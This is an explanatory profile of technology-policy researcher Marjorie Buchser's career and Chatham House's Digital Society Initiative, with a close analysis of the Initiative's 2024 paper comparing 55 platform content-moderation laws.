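# Marjorie Buchser: career in technology policy and the Chatham House Digital Society Initiative

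## Education and posts, from the World Economic Forum to UNESCO

Marjorie Buchser works on technology governance, which covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use a technology. From 2018 until at least January 2024 she ran the Digital Society Initiative, later renamed the Digital Society Programme, the technology policy research group at Chatham House in London. By 2025 she was a consultant to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Much of her recent work concerns digital platforms, such as social networks and online marketplaces. A large part of that subject is content moderation, which is how platforms decide to remove, limit or keep what users post.

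Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute founded in 1920. Chatham House (2020) reported nearly 200 full-time staff and another 150 non-resident associate fellows around the world. According to its *Impact report 2020–21* (2021), private foundations supplied 21 per cent of its income, UK government departments 17 per cent, other governments and international organisations another 17 per cent, and companies 23 per cent, including both research funding and membership fees. Facebook and Microsoft were among the supporters of its research and events that year, which is relevant because the institute publishes on technology governance, but the list does not link either company to a particular project.

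Chatham House (2017) explained in its annual review that its charter forbids it from holding an institutional view. Any paper by Buchser that it publishes therefore gives her position and that of any co-authors, not the institute's.

Besides research, the institute's other main activity is bringing officials, companies, researchers and campaigners together for discussion, often in private. Chatham House's *Annual review 2022/23* (2023), for example, reports a meeting with representatives of the spyware industry on how to curb the misuse of their tools. Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. The institute's director, Bronwen Maddox, called the Rule "an invaluable tool" in Chatham House's *Annual review 2025/26* (2026). Someone who spends years organising confidential discussions leaves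 a much thinner public record than someone who writes books.

### Degrees and the World Economic Forum

Most of the public information about Buchser's career comes from two short biographies. One is her Chatham House staff page, *Marjorie Buchser*. The other, on the *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* page, accompanied her appearance at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so the agreement between these two is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff lists in Chatham House's annual reviews are a better guide to dates because the institute compiled them at the time. Neither biography lists a post in a government, a diplomatic service or a technology company.

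Both list the same two master's degrees, without dates. One is in Comparative and International Studies from ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university of science and technology, and the other is in Political and Social Sciences from the University of Lausanne. The Internet Governance Forum version adds that Buchser graduated magna cum laude from Zurich. An unsigned profile, The Org's *Marjorie Buchser*, lists more subjects (international relations, economics, sociology and organisational leadership) but does not match them to universities.

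Buchser's earliest job with dates on record was at the World Economic Forum. According to Chatham House, she was an associate director and global leadership fellow there from 2009 to 2015, working in Geneva and New York. She led the Forum's digital innovation projects and managed its Technology Pioneers programme.

That programme selects young technology companies and introduces them to the executives and officials who attend the Forum's meetings. According to Startupticker.ch's *Koemei recognized as technology pioneer 2014*, which covered a round with 36 winners, a company had to demonstrate visionary leadership, have a working technology, and show signs of becoming a long-standing market leader.

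According to the World Economic Forum (2014), its members, its collaborators and the public nominated companies for selection, which produced hundreds of applicants. A committee of 82 technology experts, academics and venture capitalists reviewed each application and made a recommendation to the Forum. On 26 August 2014, the Forum announced 24 companies as its Technology Pioneers for 2015. They included the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, which makes very cheap computers.

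The winners received recognition and access. The Forum honoured them at a meeting in Tianjin, China, in September, where it expected more than 1,500 leaders from over 90 countries. By then the programme had chosen close to 600 companies since 2000. It chose Google in 2002, long before Buchser arrived, and Dropbox (2012) and Airbnb (2014) during her years at the Forum. No source connects her with the choice of any particular company.

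It is also unclear when she managed the programme. Olivier Schwab headed the Technology Pioneers community in 2010 and 2011, according to Building Bridges' *Olivier Schwab*, a conference biography. Fulvia Montresor took over in August 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fulvia Montresor* page. If "managed" means that Buchser was in overall charge, the years between Schwab and Montresor fit best, though 2009 is a less likely possibility. If she instead reported to the programme's head, she could have been manager at any time in 2009–15.

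The 2014 round overlapped with the change. Montresor spoke for the programme at the announcement but had started that same month, so the committee had probably done much of its reading under someone else. That could have been Buchser, but this is a guess.

### Purpose, 2015–16

After the Forum, Buchser joined Purpose, an agency that designs campaigns on social causes for paying clients and for its own projects. According to Chatham House, she was a senior strategist there in 2015–16 and worked for public and private clients on campaigns about digital inclusion (helping more people get online and use what they find there), climate change and migration. Her Internet Governance Forum biography gives the same title but doesn't mention migration.

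Neither names a client or a campaign. Purpose's page for a colleague, *Omar Hakim*, gives some idea of the work, though the projects it lists are his rather than Buchser's. Recent ones include a campaign on the inclusion of migrants for the Global Forum on Migration and Development and research on digital threats to society for Luminate.

### Chatham House, from 2016 or 2017

Chatham House's staff page does not give the date Buchser joined, but the annual reviews narrow it down. She was not among the research staff or in the director's office on 31 March 2016, but by July 2017 Chatham House listed her as "Strategy Lead" in its Energy, Environment and Resources Department. Her job at Purpose ended in 2016, so she seems most likely to have joined later that year, though early 2017 is also possible.

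So the first post was in sustainability, not technology, though neither biography makes this plain. The following summer Chatham House (2018) listed Buchser under the same title at the Hoffmann Centre for Sustainable Resource Economy, a five-person unit led by Bernice Lee. This was probably not a change of job. Lee and two others in the unit had appeared alongside Buchser in the 2017 departmental list, so the institute seems to have given an existing team its own heading. The MAVA Foundation funded the Centre, having committed £3.8 million to set it up, according to Chatham House's review for 2014/15.

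The next staff list, in Chatham House's *Annual Review 2018-19* (published 25 July 2019), shows Buchser's turn to technology. She had moved to the director's office as "Head, Innovation Partnerships and Digital Society Initiative". The OECD's *Marjorie Buchser* page gives almost the same title and lists her as an observer in the expert network on AI that the OECD ran to inform its policy work. There is no record of what the "innovation partnerships" half of the job involved.

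The Internet Governance Forum biography lists Buchser as executive director of the Digital Society Programme "from 2018", but the institute's own staff lists differ slightly. The July 2018 review still places her at the Hoffmann Centre, and the July 2019 review calls her head, not executive director. The simplest explanation is that she began setting up the Initiative in the second half of 2018, or a little before the staff list was updated, and received the executive director title later. If so, the biography's date is right for the start of her work but too early for the title.

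Buchser's role in the Sustainability Accelerator, a Chatham House unit that looks for new approaches to environmental problems, is harder to date. The Internet Governance Forum biography lists the unit among the strategic projects she "spearheaded" from the director's office. The Org calls her the Accelerator's "Strategy Lead", responsible for developing strategy for its first three years. But the team wrote in Chatham House's *A birthday retrospective* (2024) that the Accelerator turned three in May 2024, so it began in May 2021. By then Buchser had been running the Initiative for well over two years.

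The Org's profile may well have used the Accelerator's name for Buchser's earlier job at the Hoffmann Centre, from which the Accelerator grew. The MAVA Foundation funded both, giving £10 million for the Accelerator, and Chatham House presented the Accelerator in 2021 as building on the Centre's previous five years of work. Buchser held the same title, "Strategy Lead", at the Centre in 2018, and the Centre's first three years, counting from about 2016, would cover that time. She may still have helped plan the Accelerator, as the word "spearheaded" suggests, and a post in the director's office would have made that easy. But she did not run it. Chatham House's *Stepping into 'The Rift'* names Ana Yang as its former head and David Gunn as Yang's successor.

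According to Chatham House, Buchser also advises the Democracy Club, a non-partisan organisation that tries to improve democracy through digital tools and transparency. The Org lists her as Chatham House's representative at the Partnership on AI, a body that develops good practice for AI and hosts discussion of its effects on society. Neither source gives dates, and only the Chatham House page comes from an employer.

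### Leaving the directorship, and UNESCO

No published source gives the date Buchser stopped running the Initiative. A January 2024 Chatham House paper on regulating digital platforms still named her as executive director, so she stopped no earlier than that month. Chatham House's page on her successor, Alex Krasodomski, gives the title of director of the Digital Society Programme but no start date, so it doesn't establish the latest possible date.

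The annual reviews were useful for the early years but don't help here. In 2021 Robin Niblett, then the institute's director, explained that it had revised the format to focus on policy impact, and that year's contents page has no staff list. The same is true of the 2022/23 review and of Chatham House's *Annual review 2023/24* (2024), which would have been the most useful.

Buchser's later role at Chatham House is "consulting fellow" on the institute's staff page and "Senior Advisor and Associate Fellow" in her 2025 Internet Governance Forum biography. These may be different positions, since the 2019 staff lists put consulting fellows and associate fellows under separate headings. She may have moved from one to the other, or one page may be out of date. The staff page also leaves out UNESCO and the executive directorship, which was the main job of her career.

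The 2025 biography also describes her time at Chatham House as "nearly a decade". Counting from 2016 or 2017, the period up to January 2024 is between six and a half and eight years, so the description is accurate only if it includes her years as a fellow and adviser.

At UNESCO, Buchser is a senior consultant with the section for Freedom of Expression and Safety of Journalists, according to the Internet Governance Forum. The start date is again missing. She helps implement UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023), focusing on how advanced AI affects freedom of expression and access to information. The Org instead describes her as "developing" such guidelines. The Forum's version seems more likely, because UNESCO published the text in 2023, while Buchser still headed the Initiative. She could conceivably have contributed to the drafting from there, but neither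 biography mentions it.

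## What the Digital Society Initiative was for and how it worked

Chatham House worked on technology before it had a unit for the subject. According to Digital Watch's *Chatham House*, an outside summary of the institute's AI work, it published a paper on AI and warfare in early 2017. Robin Niblett, then the director, told a public meeting in December 2019 that technology questions had come up in all of the institute's research areas for years. He said technology was "so interwoven with all aspects of policy" and that the Initiative was an attempt to capture that.

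In Chatham House's transcript of the meeting, Niblett dates the Initiative's founding to "about a year and a half ago", or roughly June 2018. This approximate date fits the staff lists, which still had Buchser in her previous job that July. Her Internet Governance Forum biography describes the Initiative as the institute's "inaugural research program on technology policy". That description is fair if it means the first unit devoted to the whole subject, since the International Security Department had already worked on parts of it.

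The fullest description of the Initiative's remit from Buchser's time is in Chatham House's 2018/19 annual review. The Initiative was to bring policymakers, technologists and industry leaders together and recommend policies that would "maximize the beneficial use of technologies". Its three areas of work were inclusive technology governance, sustainable and equitable growth, and emerging threats and human safety.

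These areas were more or less the institute's own three aims with technology added. The same review listed those aims as fairer and more sustainable growth, keeping tensions between states from becoming wider conflicts, and better systems of governance. The overlap supports Niblett's account of why the Initiative existed. Chatham House also credited the Initiative with helping to develop and diversify the technology work of the other research departments.

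The present remit differs in emphasis from the 2019 text. Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme*, an undated page with a photograph from February 2024, starts from the claim that technology governance is lagging behind technology. Growth is no longer a heading. The seven research areas now include AI, disinformation, data governance, the role of industry and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as online identity and payments. The page also describes companies as new centres of power, whereas the 2019 text mentions industry leaders only as people to bring into the discussion. Both texts include work with other departments and convening, which usually means hosting meetings.

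In its first year the Initiative held "community meetings" to get advice on its direction and find new research subjects, according to Chatham House. One meeting, on technology, society and ethics, included European policymakers, leading technology companies and members of the institute's Commission on Democracy and Technology, which was studying how technological change affects democratic government.

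Another took place in Menlo Park, California, in collaboration with the office of Denmark's technology ambassador. Its subject was the "splinternet", the fragmentation of the internet into national or regional parts with incompatible rules. So at least some of the meetings came before the research, and the people the Initiative hoped to influence helped choose its questions. This is a good way to find out what officials and companies need to know, but it also gives companies some say over what a policy institute studies about them.

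### The meeting on technology and diplomacy

The December 2019 meeting is much better documented than those two because it was on the record. The Chatham House transcript is undated, but one speaker said that Britain was "on the eve of our election", which took place on 12 December 2019, and another said that NATO leaders had met in London the previous week, which they did on 3 and 4 December. The meeting therefore took place between 9 and 11 December, and on the 11th if "eve" was literal.

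Niblett, who chaired the meeting, introduced Buchser, who was sitting at the front, as the person who ran the Initiative. He said the meeting added to a series of events on technology and policy. Buchser does not speak in the transcript, so it is evidence of how the Initiative's subject was presented to an audience, not of her own opinions.

The main speaker was Casper Klynge, Denmark's technology ambassador and one of the first diplomats to hold such a post. He had moved to Silicon Valley about two and a half years earlier and worked from there, with staff in Copenhagen and, Niblett believed, Beijing. He dealt mainly with large technology companies but also with governments. He collected information for Danish ministers and officials making technology policy, and put Denmark's views to the companies on matters such as content moderation, which he said made the job like any other ambassador's.

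Klynge argued for the post by comparing the companies' influence with that of countries. Denmark has embassies because events in other countries affect it, and by 2019 the decisions of a few companies affected Danes at least as much as events in many countries did. Some companies had also begun to act in areas once reserved for states. His example was Microsoft's campaign for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a proposed international agreement on conduct in cyberspace. He thought Denmark had to deal with the companies whether these changes were good or bad.

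Niblett was not sure that technology companies were so unusual. He pointed out that they were expanding their offices in Washington and asking governments for clearer policy, much as fossil fuel companies were asking for clarity about a carbon tax. Perhaps they had simply grown faster than regulation could follow. If so, the Danish post was an "early outpost", and within two or three years digital diplomacy would take place in Washington, Brussels, Beijing or the United Nations, like most other diplomacy.

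Klynge agreed in part that governments still made the final decisions and that his office supplemented traditional diplomacy without replacing it. But he thought the companies were broader than ExxonMobil or Shell. Google sold advertising, ran a search engine, and worked on healthcare and self-driving cars, and each business supported the others. He therefore thought governments should treat such a company as "an entity with an impact on global affairs", though not as a state.

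This answers only half of Niblett's question. Breadth may make a company more important, but it doesn't explain why a diplomat should be near its headquarters instead of in the capital where legislators write the rules. Klynge later gave a better reason when he said that the Danish government did not fully understand the current state of technology, and that its policies and understanding were falling further behind every year. A diplomat based near the companies might learn things that an official in Copenhagen could not.

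But his own experience suggests that being close had limits. When he raised illegal content with executives, they usually told him that they removed 99 per cent of it. He had learned to ask how much material the other 1 per cent was, where it came from and what the company was doing about it. Those conversations ended "rather quickly". Klynge concluded that companies calling for regulation had to become more transparent first, because "you cannot regulate if you're half blind".

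Of the other three speakers, Liane Saunders, director of strategy at the Foreign Office, wanted officials to talk to companies while a technology was still in development. She recalled a specialist admitting that the builders of early social media had worried more about criminals than about manipulation by hostile states, a risk she suspected a government would have considered. Tiina Intelmann, Estonia's ambassador in London, warned against regulating too much and argued that many existing rules should apply online as they do elsewhere. Ashish Jaiman, from Microsoft's Defending Democracy Program, agreed about existing rules and said that hard regulation could hold back innovation.

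Much of the discussion concerned the multi-stakeholder approach, which gives companies, civil society and technical experts a say in decisions alongside governments. Niblett asked whether the world might split between countries that used this approach and countries, including China, where the state set the rules from above. Saunders replied that the two could be combined and that it depended on the technology.

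A student from the London School of Economics then asked whether states that brought companies into policymaking would lose sovereignty to them. Klynge said they would probably lose some of their power to govern, but would "lose it altogether" by staying out. His answer was frank but is hard to test. He did not consider that a government might consult companies for information and still keep them out of the decision.

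The hour-long event gave the institute a public record of disagreements that a researcher could follow up, about how much companies should disclose, who should set the rules, and whether existing law was enough. It produced no joint statement or research paper, and nobody presented new research. The institute also used the subject to reach students, through an essay competition in its magazine, *The World Today*, on being technology ambassador for a day.

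### Staff, partners and money

The Initiative began with very few staff. In Chatham House's staff list for 2018/19, Buchser is the only employee with the Initiative in her title, and she split her time between it and "innovation partnerships". Its two associate fellows were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI, and Jennifer Zhu Scott, whom it shared with the Asia-Pacific Programme. Russell took part in a debate on governing technological disruption at the institute's London Conference.

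Money may have been one reason for this. The institute ran an overall deficit of £800,000 that year, and its permanent research staff shrank for the first time in many years. A unit with one head in the director's office, drawing on colleagues elsewhere, cost less than a new department would have.

The Initiative later grew, and Buchser's Internet Governance Forum biography refers to a "multidisciplinary research team" without giving its size. Researcher Isabella Wilkinson joined from Chatham House's International Security Programme where, according to Chatham House's *Isabella Wilkinson*, she had been a research associate covering cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender. Digital Watch names that programme and the Initiative as the two parts of the institute that worked on AI policy.

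The Danish ambassador's office is the only outside partner linked to a particular Initiative event in the 2018/19 review. Chatham House listed Microsoft, Huawei, the security company Symantec and DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research group at Google's AI company, among the supporters of its research and events that year, but did not link any of them to the Initiative. Microsoft's support is still relevant to the December 2019 transcript, in which a Microsoft manager argues against heavy regulation. Meta supported one later project, the 2024 paper on regulating platforms.

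Buchser also represented the institute in two outside bodies concerned with AI. The OECD lists her as an observer in its network of AI experts, under non-governmental organisations. Observers in such groups can usually follow the discussions without being full members. The entry does not describe her tasks, but it gives the job title she held in 2019, which suggests that she joined fairly early in her time at the Initiative.

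The only source for her role at the Partnership on AI is The Org, a directory of company staff, which is weaker evidence. As Chatham House's representative, Buchser would have been the institute's contact for the Partnership's work on good practice and public understanding of AI. Neither source links her to a particular recommendation or report, so the two roles are better evidence of whom she met than of what she contributed.

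### Publications and events

According to the Internet Governance Forum, Buchser oversaw projects on data flows, AI and digital platforms. She did not necessarily write up their results, and the only substantial publication that clearly carries her name is the 2024 platform paper, which has several authors.

The largest AI publication with roots in these years is a collection of essays about global governance. It began in 2023, when Chatham House asked its network of technology and policy experts for their big questions about AI. The institute planned it as the first of a series. The essays present the views of their contributors, who came from industry, government and elsewhere, and there is no evidence that Buchser was one of them.

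M. L. Cummings, Heather Roff, Kenneth Cukier, Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce wrote *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* for other departments, not for the Initiative. The report, which sometimes appears in summaries of the institute's AI work, came out in June 2018, just as the Initiative was starting.

The range of the work is clearer from the several public events that Chatham House lists under the Digital Society Programme. The subjects of some date them to Buchser's years as head. One concerned social media regulation after Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021. Another examined what the British government's November 2023 AI summit could achieve. In an undated discussion, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox spoke about Britain's role in global AI governance. An undated panel discussed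 the future of data flows across borders.

The institute held other events on related subjects without naming the department responsible. UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, reported on a Chatham House webinar of 15 February 2021 on how governments and businesses should negotiate over data. Chatham House also lists discussions of what the splinternet would mean for emerging economies and of cooperation on technology governance, with a focus on Kenya, India, Nigeria and South Africa. These may have involved the Initiative, but neither it nor Buchser appears in the listings. She has no known publication of her own on AI in Africa or in developing countries generally.

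*Can global technology governance anticipate the future?*, a short article Chatham House published on 27 April 2021, deals with the Initiative's subject. Its authorship is unconfirmed, so it can't serve as evidence of Buchser's views.

The article describes three obstacles to regulation. Technology changes faster than law, officials know much less about it than the companies do, and data moves across borders, beyond regulators' jurisdiction. It recommends "anticipatory" governance, which in practice mostly means rules that can adapt. The European Union's proposed Digital Services Act, for example, combined legal duties to be transparent with codes of conduct that are easier to update. Britain's planned online safety law focused more on companies' procedures than on individual posts, so it could cover new kinds of content. Both were still proposals, so the article could explain why they might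 work but had no results to report. It also acknowledges that many states lacked the staff and institutions to run such schemes.

### The Programme under Alex Krasodomski

Public sources do not make clear when the Initiative was renamed a Programme. A 2024 author note for Wilkinson uses "Digital Society Initiative", while Buchser's 2025 Internet Governance Forum biography uses "Programme". This suggests the name changed in 2024 or the first half of 2025, but biographies can keep old names. Chatham House's page on Buchser uses both names, one in her title and the other in the sentence below it.

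Alex Krasodomski succeeded her as head. Until 2022 he was research director at Demos, another London policy institute, where he also directed the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, according to Chatham House. He had also co-founded an AI company, CASM Technology. SNF Nostos' *Alex Krasodomski-Jones*, a conference biography, confirms that he was director in 2026.

His recent work is less hopeful about cooperation than the Initiative was when it first described its plan to "forge a community of action". In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become politically possible only in a crisis, once doing nothing becomes too damaging. They therefore wanted governments to prepare for one. They recommended diplomatic back channels, comparable to Cold War "red phones", and better ways for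 AI companies to share information with governments, because the companies hold most of the data on what their systems can do and how they fail (Chatham House, 2026).

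## The 2024 paper on regulating digital platforms

In *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) compared 55 laws and proposals and asked how countries could bring their rules closer together while keeping the internet open. They looked only at laws governing how platforms moderate content, leaving out other areas of platform regulation such as privacy and competition.

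Six people wrote the paper. Yasmin Afina, Buchser, Alex Krasodomski, Nikki Sun and Rowan Wilkinson were current or former members of the Initiative. Jacqueline Rowe worked for Global Partners Digital, a company specialising in human rights and digital technology that supplied much of the data. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed most, and no source attributes a chapter to Buchser.

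A footnote credits the April 2021 article on "anticipatory" governance to Buchser and H. Moynihan, so the article is evidence of views Buchser shared with a co-author. The 2024 paper cites it in support of co-regulation, in which the law sets duties and companies have some freedom in how they meet them.

The authors also thank Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, "for supporting this project", without giving a sum or describing the support. Some of the conclusions suit Meta, which has to comply with many of these laws. The authors want rules to be more alike across borders and object to laws that threaten platform staff with prison. But free-speech campaigners also object to those laws, and other passages are less convenient for Meta. The authors warn that the biggest platforms could end up defining best practice, and they want funding for technology developed outside "US-centric investment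 models". Readers can check the list of laws, but they would find it much harder to detect a funder's influence on the choice of questions or recommendations.

### How the authors compared the laws

The researchers began with Global Partners Digital's existing records, then added published surveys, advice from local experts and their own searches. This produced 137 laws and proposals in 95 jurisdictions. According to Chatham House's *Appendix 1*, they dropped 82 of them:

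- 21 only exempted platforms from liability
- 17 had nothing to do with content moderation
- 17 applied to internet providers, the media or regulators, not to platforms
- 11 were proposals that had stalled or had little chance of passing
- 11 had no usable text or translation
- 5 were no longer in force

The remaining 55 came from 41 jurisdictions. As of October 2022, 35 were in force, 11 were bills and nine were earlier drafts. Canada's entry was a discussion guide with a technical paper.

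This filter left no American laws in the sample. The researchers removed Section 230, which shields US platforms from most liability for what users post, as a simple exemption. The paper's percentages therefore cover only governments that had decided to impose duties, or were considering it, and can't show how many had decided against it. They also give every law the same weight, so Singapore, with three entries, counts almost as much as the European Union, which has 27 member states and four entries.

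The researchers answered 29 yes/no questions about each law, such as whether it imposes fines, whether an independent authority enforces it, and whether platforms must offer an appeal. They then calculated a Jaccard score for each pair of laws by dividing the number of questions with a yes for both laws by the number with a yes for at least one.

In an invented example, two laws share 8 yeses and 15 noes and differ on the other 6 questions. They agree on 23 of 29 questions, or 79 per cent. But the Jaccard score ignores the shared noes, so it is 8 divided by 14, or 0.57.

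Ignoring shared noes makes sense because some say little about how similar two laws are. Hardly any of the laws require platforms to store data locally, for example, so lacking that requirement doesn't make two laws much alike. But ignoring shared noes also makes short laws look less alike. If the invented pair shared only 2 yeses and 21 noes, they would still agree on 23 questions, but their score would fall to 2 divided by 8, or 0.25. Some entries in the sample are just a few clauses in a broader law, so part of the reported variety may come from differences in length.

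The researchers put the scores into Gephi, a program that draws networks, to make a map with similar laws close together. The map did not divide the laws into groups, so the researchers chose the five groups themselves, with advice from experts, and left out laws that fitted none. When Afina presented early results in December 2022, she described three groups, and the one later named "strict custody" was called "firm regimes". The researchers call the final five groups "primarily illustrative" and acknowledge that adding or removing data could change the map significantly.

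### What the laws require

Of the 55 laws, 76 per cent require platforms to remove prohibited content once they are notified of it. Penalties include fines in 71 per cent of the laws, restricting or blocking the platform in 51 per cent, and prison for employees in 22 per cent.

Far fewer laws address how a platform works. Only 16 per cent require an independent audit and only 4 per cent require regular reports on advertising revenue, although advertising greatly influences what platforms show people. The authors conclude that governments agree more about removing bad content than about the systems that spread it.

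| Approach | Laws | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict custody | 10 | Prison terms for platform staff; often covers content that is legal but considered harmful | Mali, Singapore, Syria |
| Independent regulation | 9 | A regulator separate from government, with limits on its powers to protect free expression | Australia, Ireland, UK |
| User rights and capacities | 17 | Complaints, appeals and transparency reports; removal after notice | Brazil, Germany, India |
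| Extensive platform monitoring | 5 | Platforms must search for prohibited content themselves, including some legal content | Belarus, China, Russia |
| Data localisation | 5 | Platforms must store user data in the country; no independent regulator | Pakistan, Turkey, Vietnam |

A law can belong to more than one group. The paper puts New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act under independent regulation because it has an independent regulator and protections for free expression, and under strict custody because it allows prison sentences. Those sentences apply to an individual who controls a site and defies a court order, which could "conceivably" include a platform's owner. The strict custody classification places New Zealand in the same group as Syria. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave New Zealand 99 points out of 100 in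 2021 and Syria 1.

User rights was the most popular approach but also the least settled. Nine of its 17 laws were still bills or drafts in October 2022, including those from Brazil, Israel, Poland and the UK.

Some of the counts are also inconsistent. All ten strict custody laws supposedly allow prison terms and only one user rights law does, yet draft rules from Bangladesh and Nigeria appear in both lists. Five data localisation laws would be 9 per cent of the sample, but the paper's table gives 7 per cent. These slips don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of one or two laws.

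### African laws and the Addis Ababa roundtable

Seven of the 55 entries came from Africa: one each from Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi, Mali and Tanzania, and two proposals from Nigeria. The paper lists all but the Ethiopian and Kenyan entries under strict custody. Mali's cybercrime law allows prison terms of up to two years for local employees of service providers, and Tanzania's rules prohibit ridiculing the country or its flag. The paper also names Kenya, Malawi and Tanzania as countries that separate the regulator from government, so formal independence did not rule out harsh penalties. The sample is small for a whole continent and includes nothing from North Africa.

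The authors tested their early findings at two roundtables in 2022. The first was a private online session on Latin America in November. The second was a public session in Addis Ababa on 1 December, during that year's Internet Governance Forum. The Forum's *Do Diverging Platform Regulations Risk an Open Internet?* (2022) lists Buchser first among the five organisers, but she does not speak in the transcript.

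'Gbenga Sesan, of the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, explained why regulation in Africa had become more political. Governments had once concentrated on getting people online, but as Nigeria went from 200,000 internet users to 11 million and later to 86 million, politicians began to care what those people posted. Sesan said that regulation in many African countries now meant control to protect the state, when it should mean standards that protect everyone. His example was Nigeria's ban on Twitter, which the government had imposed with a memo.

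An official from the African Telecommunications Union objected to the tone. He thought campaigners were talking to each other and that governments should be there to explain themselves. He also suspected an attempt to present Western values as universal. Sesan replied that governments often ignored invitations to such discussions, and that human rights were "human values", not Western ones.

Speakers at the session also disagreed about the project's aim. Meg Chang, from Meta, thought a global baseline was possible, for example on transparency. Owen Bennett, from the British regulator Ofcom, said that harmonising the laws was probably impossible and in some respects undesirable, because countries had different problems. He suggested aligning the tools instead, such as risk assessments and transparency reports, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript. The final paper is closer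 to Bennett's position. It describes global alignment as "unlikely" and mostly recommends cooperation between regulators.

### The argument

The paper's premise is that no national model is winning. The United States has the dominant companies but can't agree on a federal law. The European Union has the most influential rules, but enforcement is weak and it has no equivalent of China's complete package of equipment, standards and services for developing countries. Few governments could copy China's control of its internet, because that takes enormous resources and American platforms are already established in most places. Britain may have gained some influence by moving early, but the paper predicts that attention will stay on Brussels.

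The comparison of laws supports this only in part. It shows that rules differed, and *Online Safety Regulations Around the World* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also found "considerable diversity" among 26 regulations in 19 jurisdictions. But a list from a single month can't show whether laws are converging on one approach. The list was also too early to include any law modelled on the EU's finished Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create and entered into force on 16 November 2022. The 2024 paper predicts that the act's audit and transparency rules will become templates for others.

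They infer from this diversity that fragmentation is likely. They see governments pursuing digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology, data and online activity in their territory. They think only China has both the will and the ability to build a fully separate internet. Elsewhere, they expect a "Venn diagram" of overlapping national internets that are open to one another, though governments crudely block particular sites.

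But different laws don't necessarily produce different internets. A company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rule everywhere. One example in the paper is Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement to Congress that Facebook would extend its changes for European privacy law worldwide. Businesses can also oppose restrictions. When India restricted the programming site GitHub in 2014, protests from its technology industry soon ended the restriction.

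Izaan Khan, a participant in Addis Ababa, described a danger other than fragmentation. If a government can threaten a platform's local staff with prison and demand that the platform remove a post globally, the internet might remain unified while everyone has less freedom on it. That possibility would justify much of the paper's concern about human rights.

The paper then proposes that human rights could provide a common standard, because most states have already accepted them. The main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It allows a government to restrict expression only if the restriction is clearly set out in law, serves a legitimate aim (such as national security, public health or other people's rights), and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Tanzania's ban on ridiculing the flag might be set out clearly enough in law, but it would be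 hard to defend as necessary and proportionate.

The difficulty is that states sign treaties and then break them. Belarus, Russia, Syria and Vietnam are all parties to the Covenant, yet each has laws in the paper's three most restrictive groups. China has signed but not ratified it. The paper acknowledges that strict rules are concentrated in countries with low freedom scores, and that only 20 per cent of the laws require platforms to assess human rights risks.

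The paper analyses the texts of laws and not their enforcement, which makes this problem harder to see. It describes the user rights approach as the one closest to human rights, yet that group includes a Russian law on information, because its text gives users enough procedures to qualify. The same law is also in the groups for monitoring and data localisation.

The language of rights can even help a government that wants more control. Usama Khilji, speaking about Pakistan in Addis Ababa, explained that its cybercrime law copied the constitution's exceptions to free speech. The law then let the regulator interpret them, which made the regulator "judge, jury, and executioner".

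Shared standards are still useful to people who can reach an independent court. Khilji reported that Pakistani judges had found the resulting rules unconstitutional on their face and asked the government to revise them. Sesan said citizens had won cases outside their local courts over an internet shutdown in Togo and the Twitter ban in Nigeria. The automatic captions have "U.S. Court", almost certainly a mishearing of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, whose court ruled on both. The human rights premise is therefore a better basis for challenging bad laws than for expecting different governments to write similar laws.

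The paper does not claim that human rights are enough. International human rights law binds states, but private companies own the platforms. Both governments and platforms also tend to treat free expression as the only right at stake, neglecting privacy and access to information. The paper therefore ends with several kinds of recommendation.

### The recommendations

The first set of recommendations is that regulators agree on terms, exchange technical expertise and cooperate within their own national laws, starting from the existing Global Online Safety Regulators Network. This was a practical suggestion, and the network has since grown. Its *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes members from six continents and a strategy for 2025–27. There is no evidence that the paper contributed to this growth, and regulators that share a commitment to human rights are the easiest to bring together.

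On content, the authors ask governments to test their laws against the Covenant and to regulate platforms' systems more than individual posts. They also want platforms to have options between leaving a post up and taking it down, such as adding a label, showing it to fewer people or pointing readers to other sources. They say users should be able to challenge mistakes. These ideas follow from the test of proportionality, since a label restricts speech less than removal does.

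The paper also makes recommendations about the bodies that set the internet's technical standards. It says governments should hire people who understand the technology, take part in these bodies and help civil society to do so. It argues that China understands better than other major digital powers that a state gains more sovereignty by working through such institutions than against them. The paper calls for the bodies to stay politically neutral, but it also advises governments to second staff from businesses "sharing government values" and to expose the efforts of "hostile nations". These aims are in some tension, because a Chinese official could follow the same advice and call it neutral.

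Finally, the paper recommends that countries jointly pay for software that they all need, set up independent technology funds, and share particular processes or codes of practice without adopting identical laws. It gives no costs and doesn't identify which governments should go first, so the software proposals are its least developed part, although they would probably do the most to reduce dependence on American companies.

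### Are European, British and Australian rules spreading?

Shortly before the Digital Services Act took full effect, an opinion piece in Euronews (2024) predicted that many of the law's effects would stay inside the EU. But two years later, *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, treated the spread of European digital rules as an established fact and called it "regulatory imperialism". ITIF bases much of its case on data protection, where countries have had longer to copy the EU, so the report is weaker evidence about content moderation.

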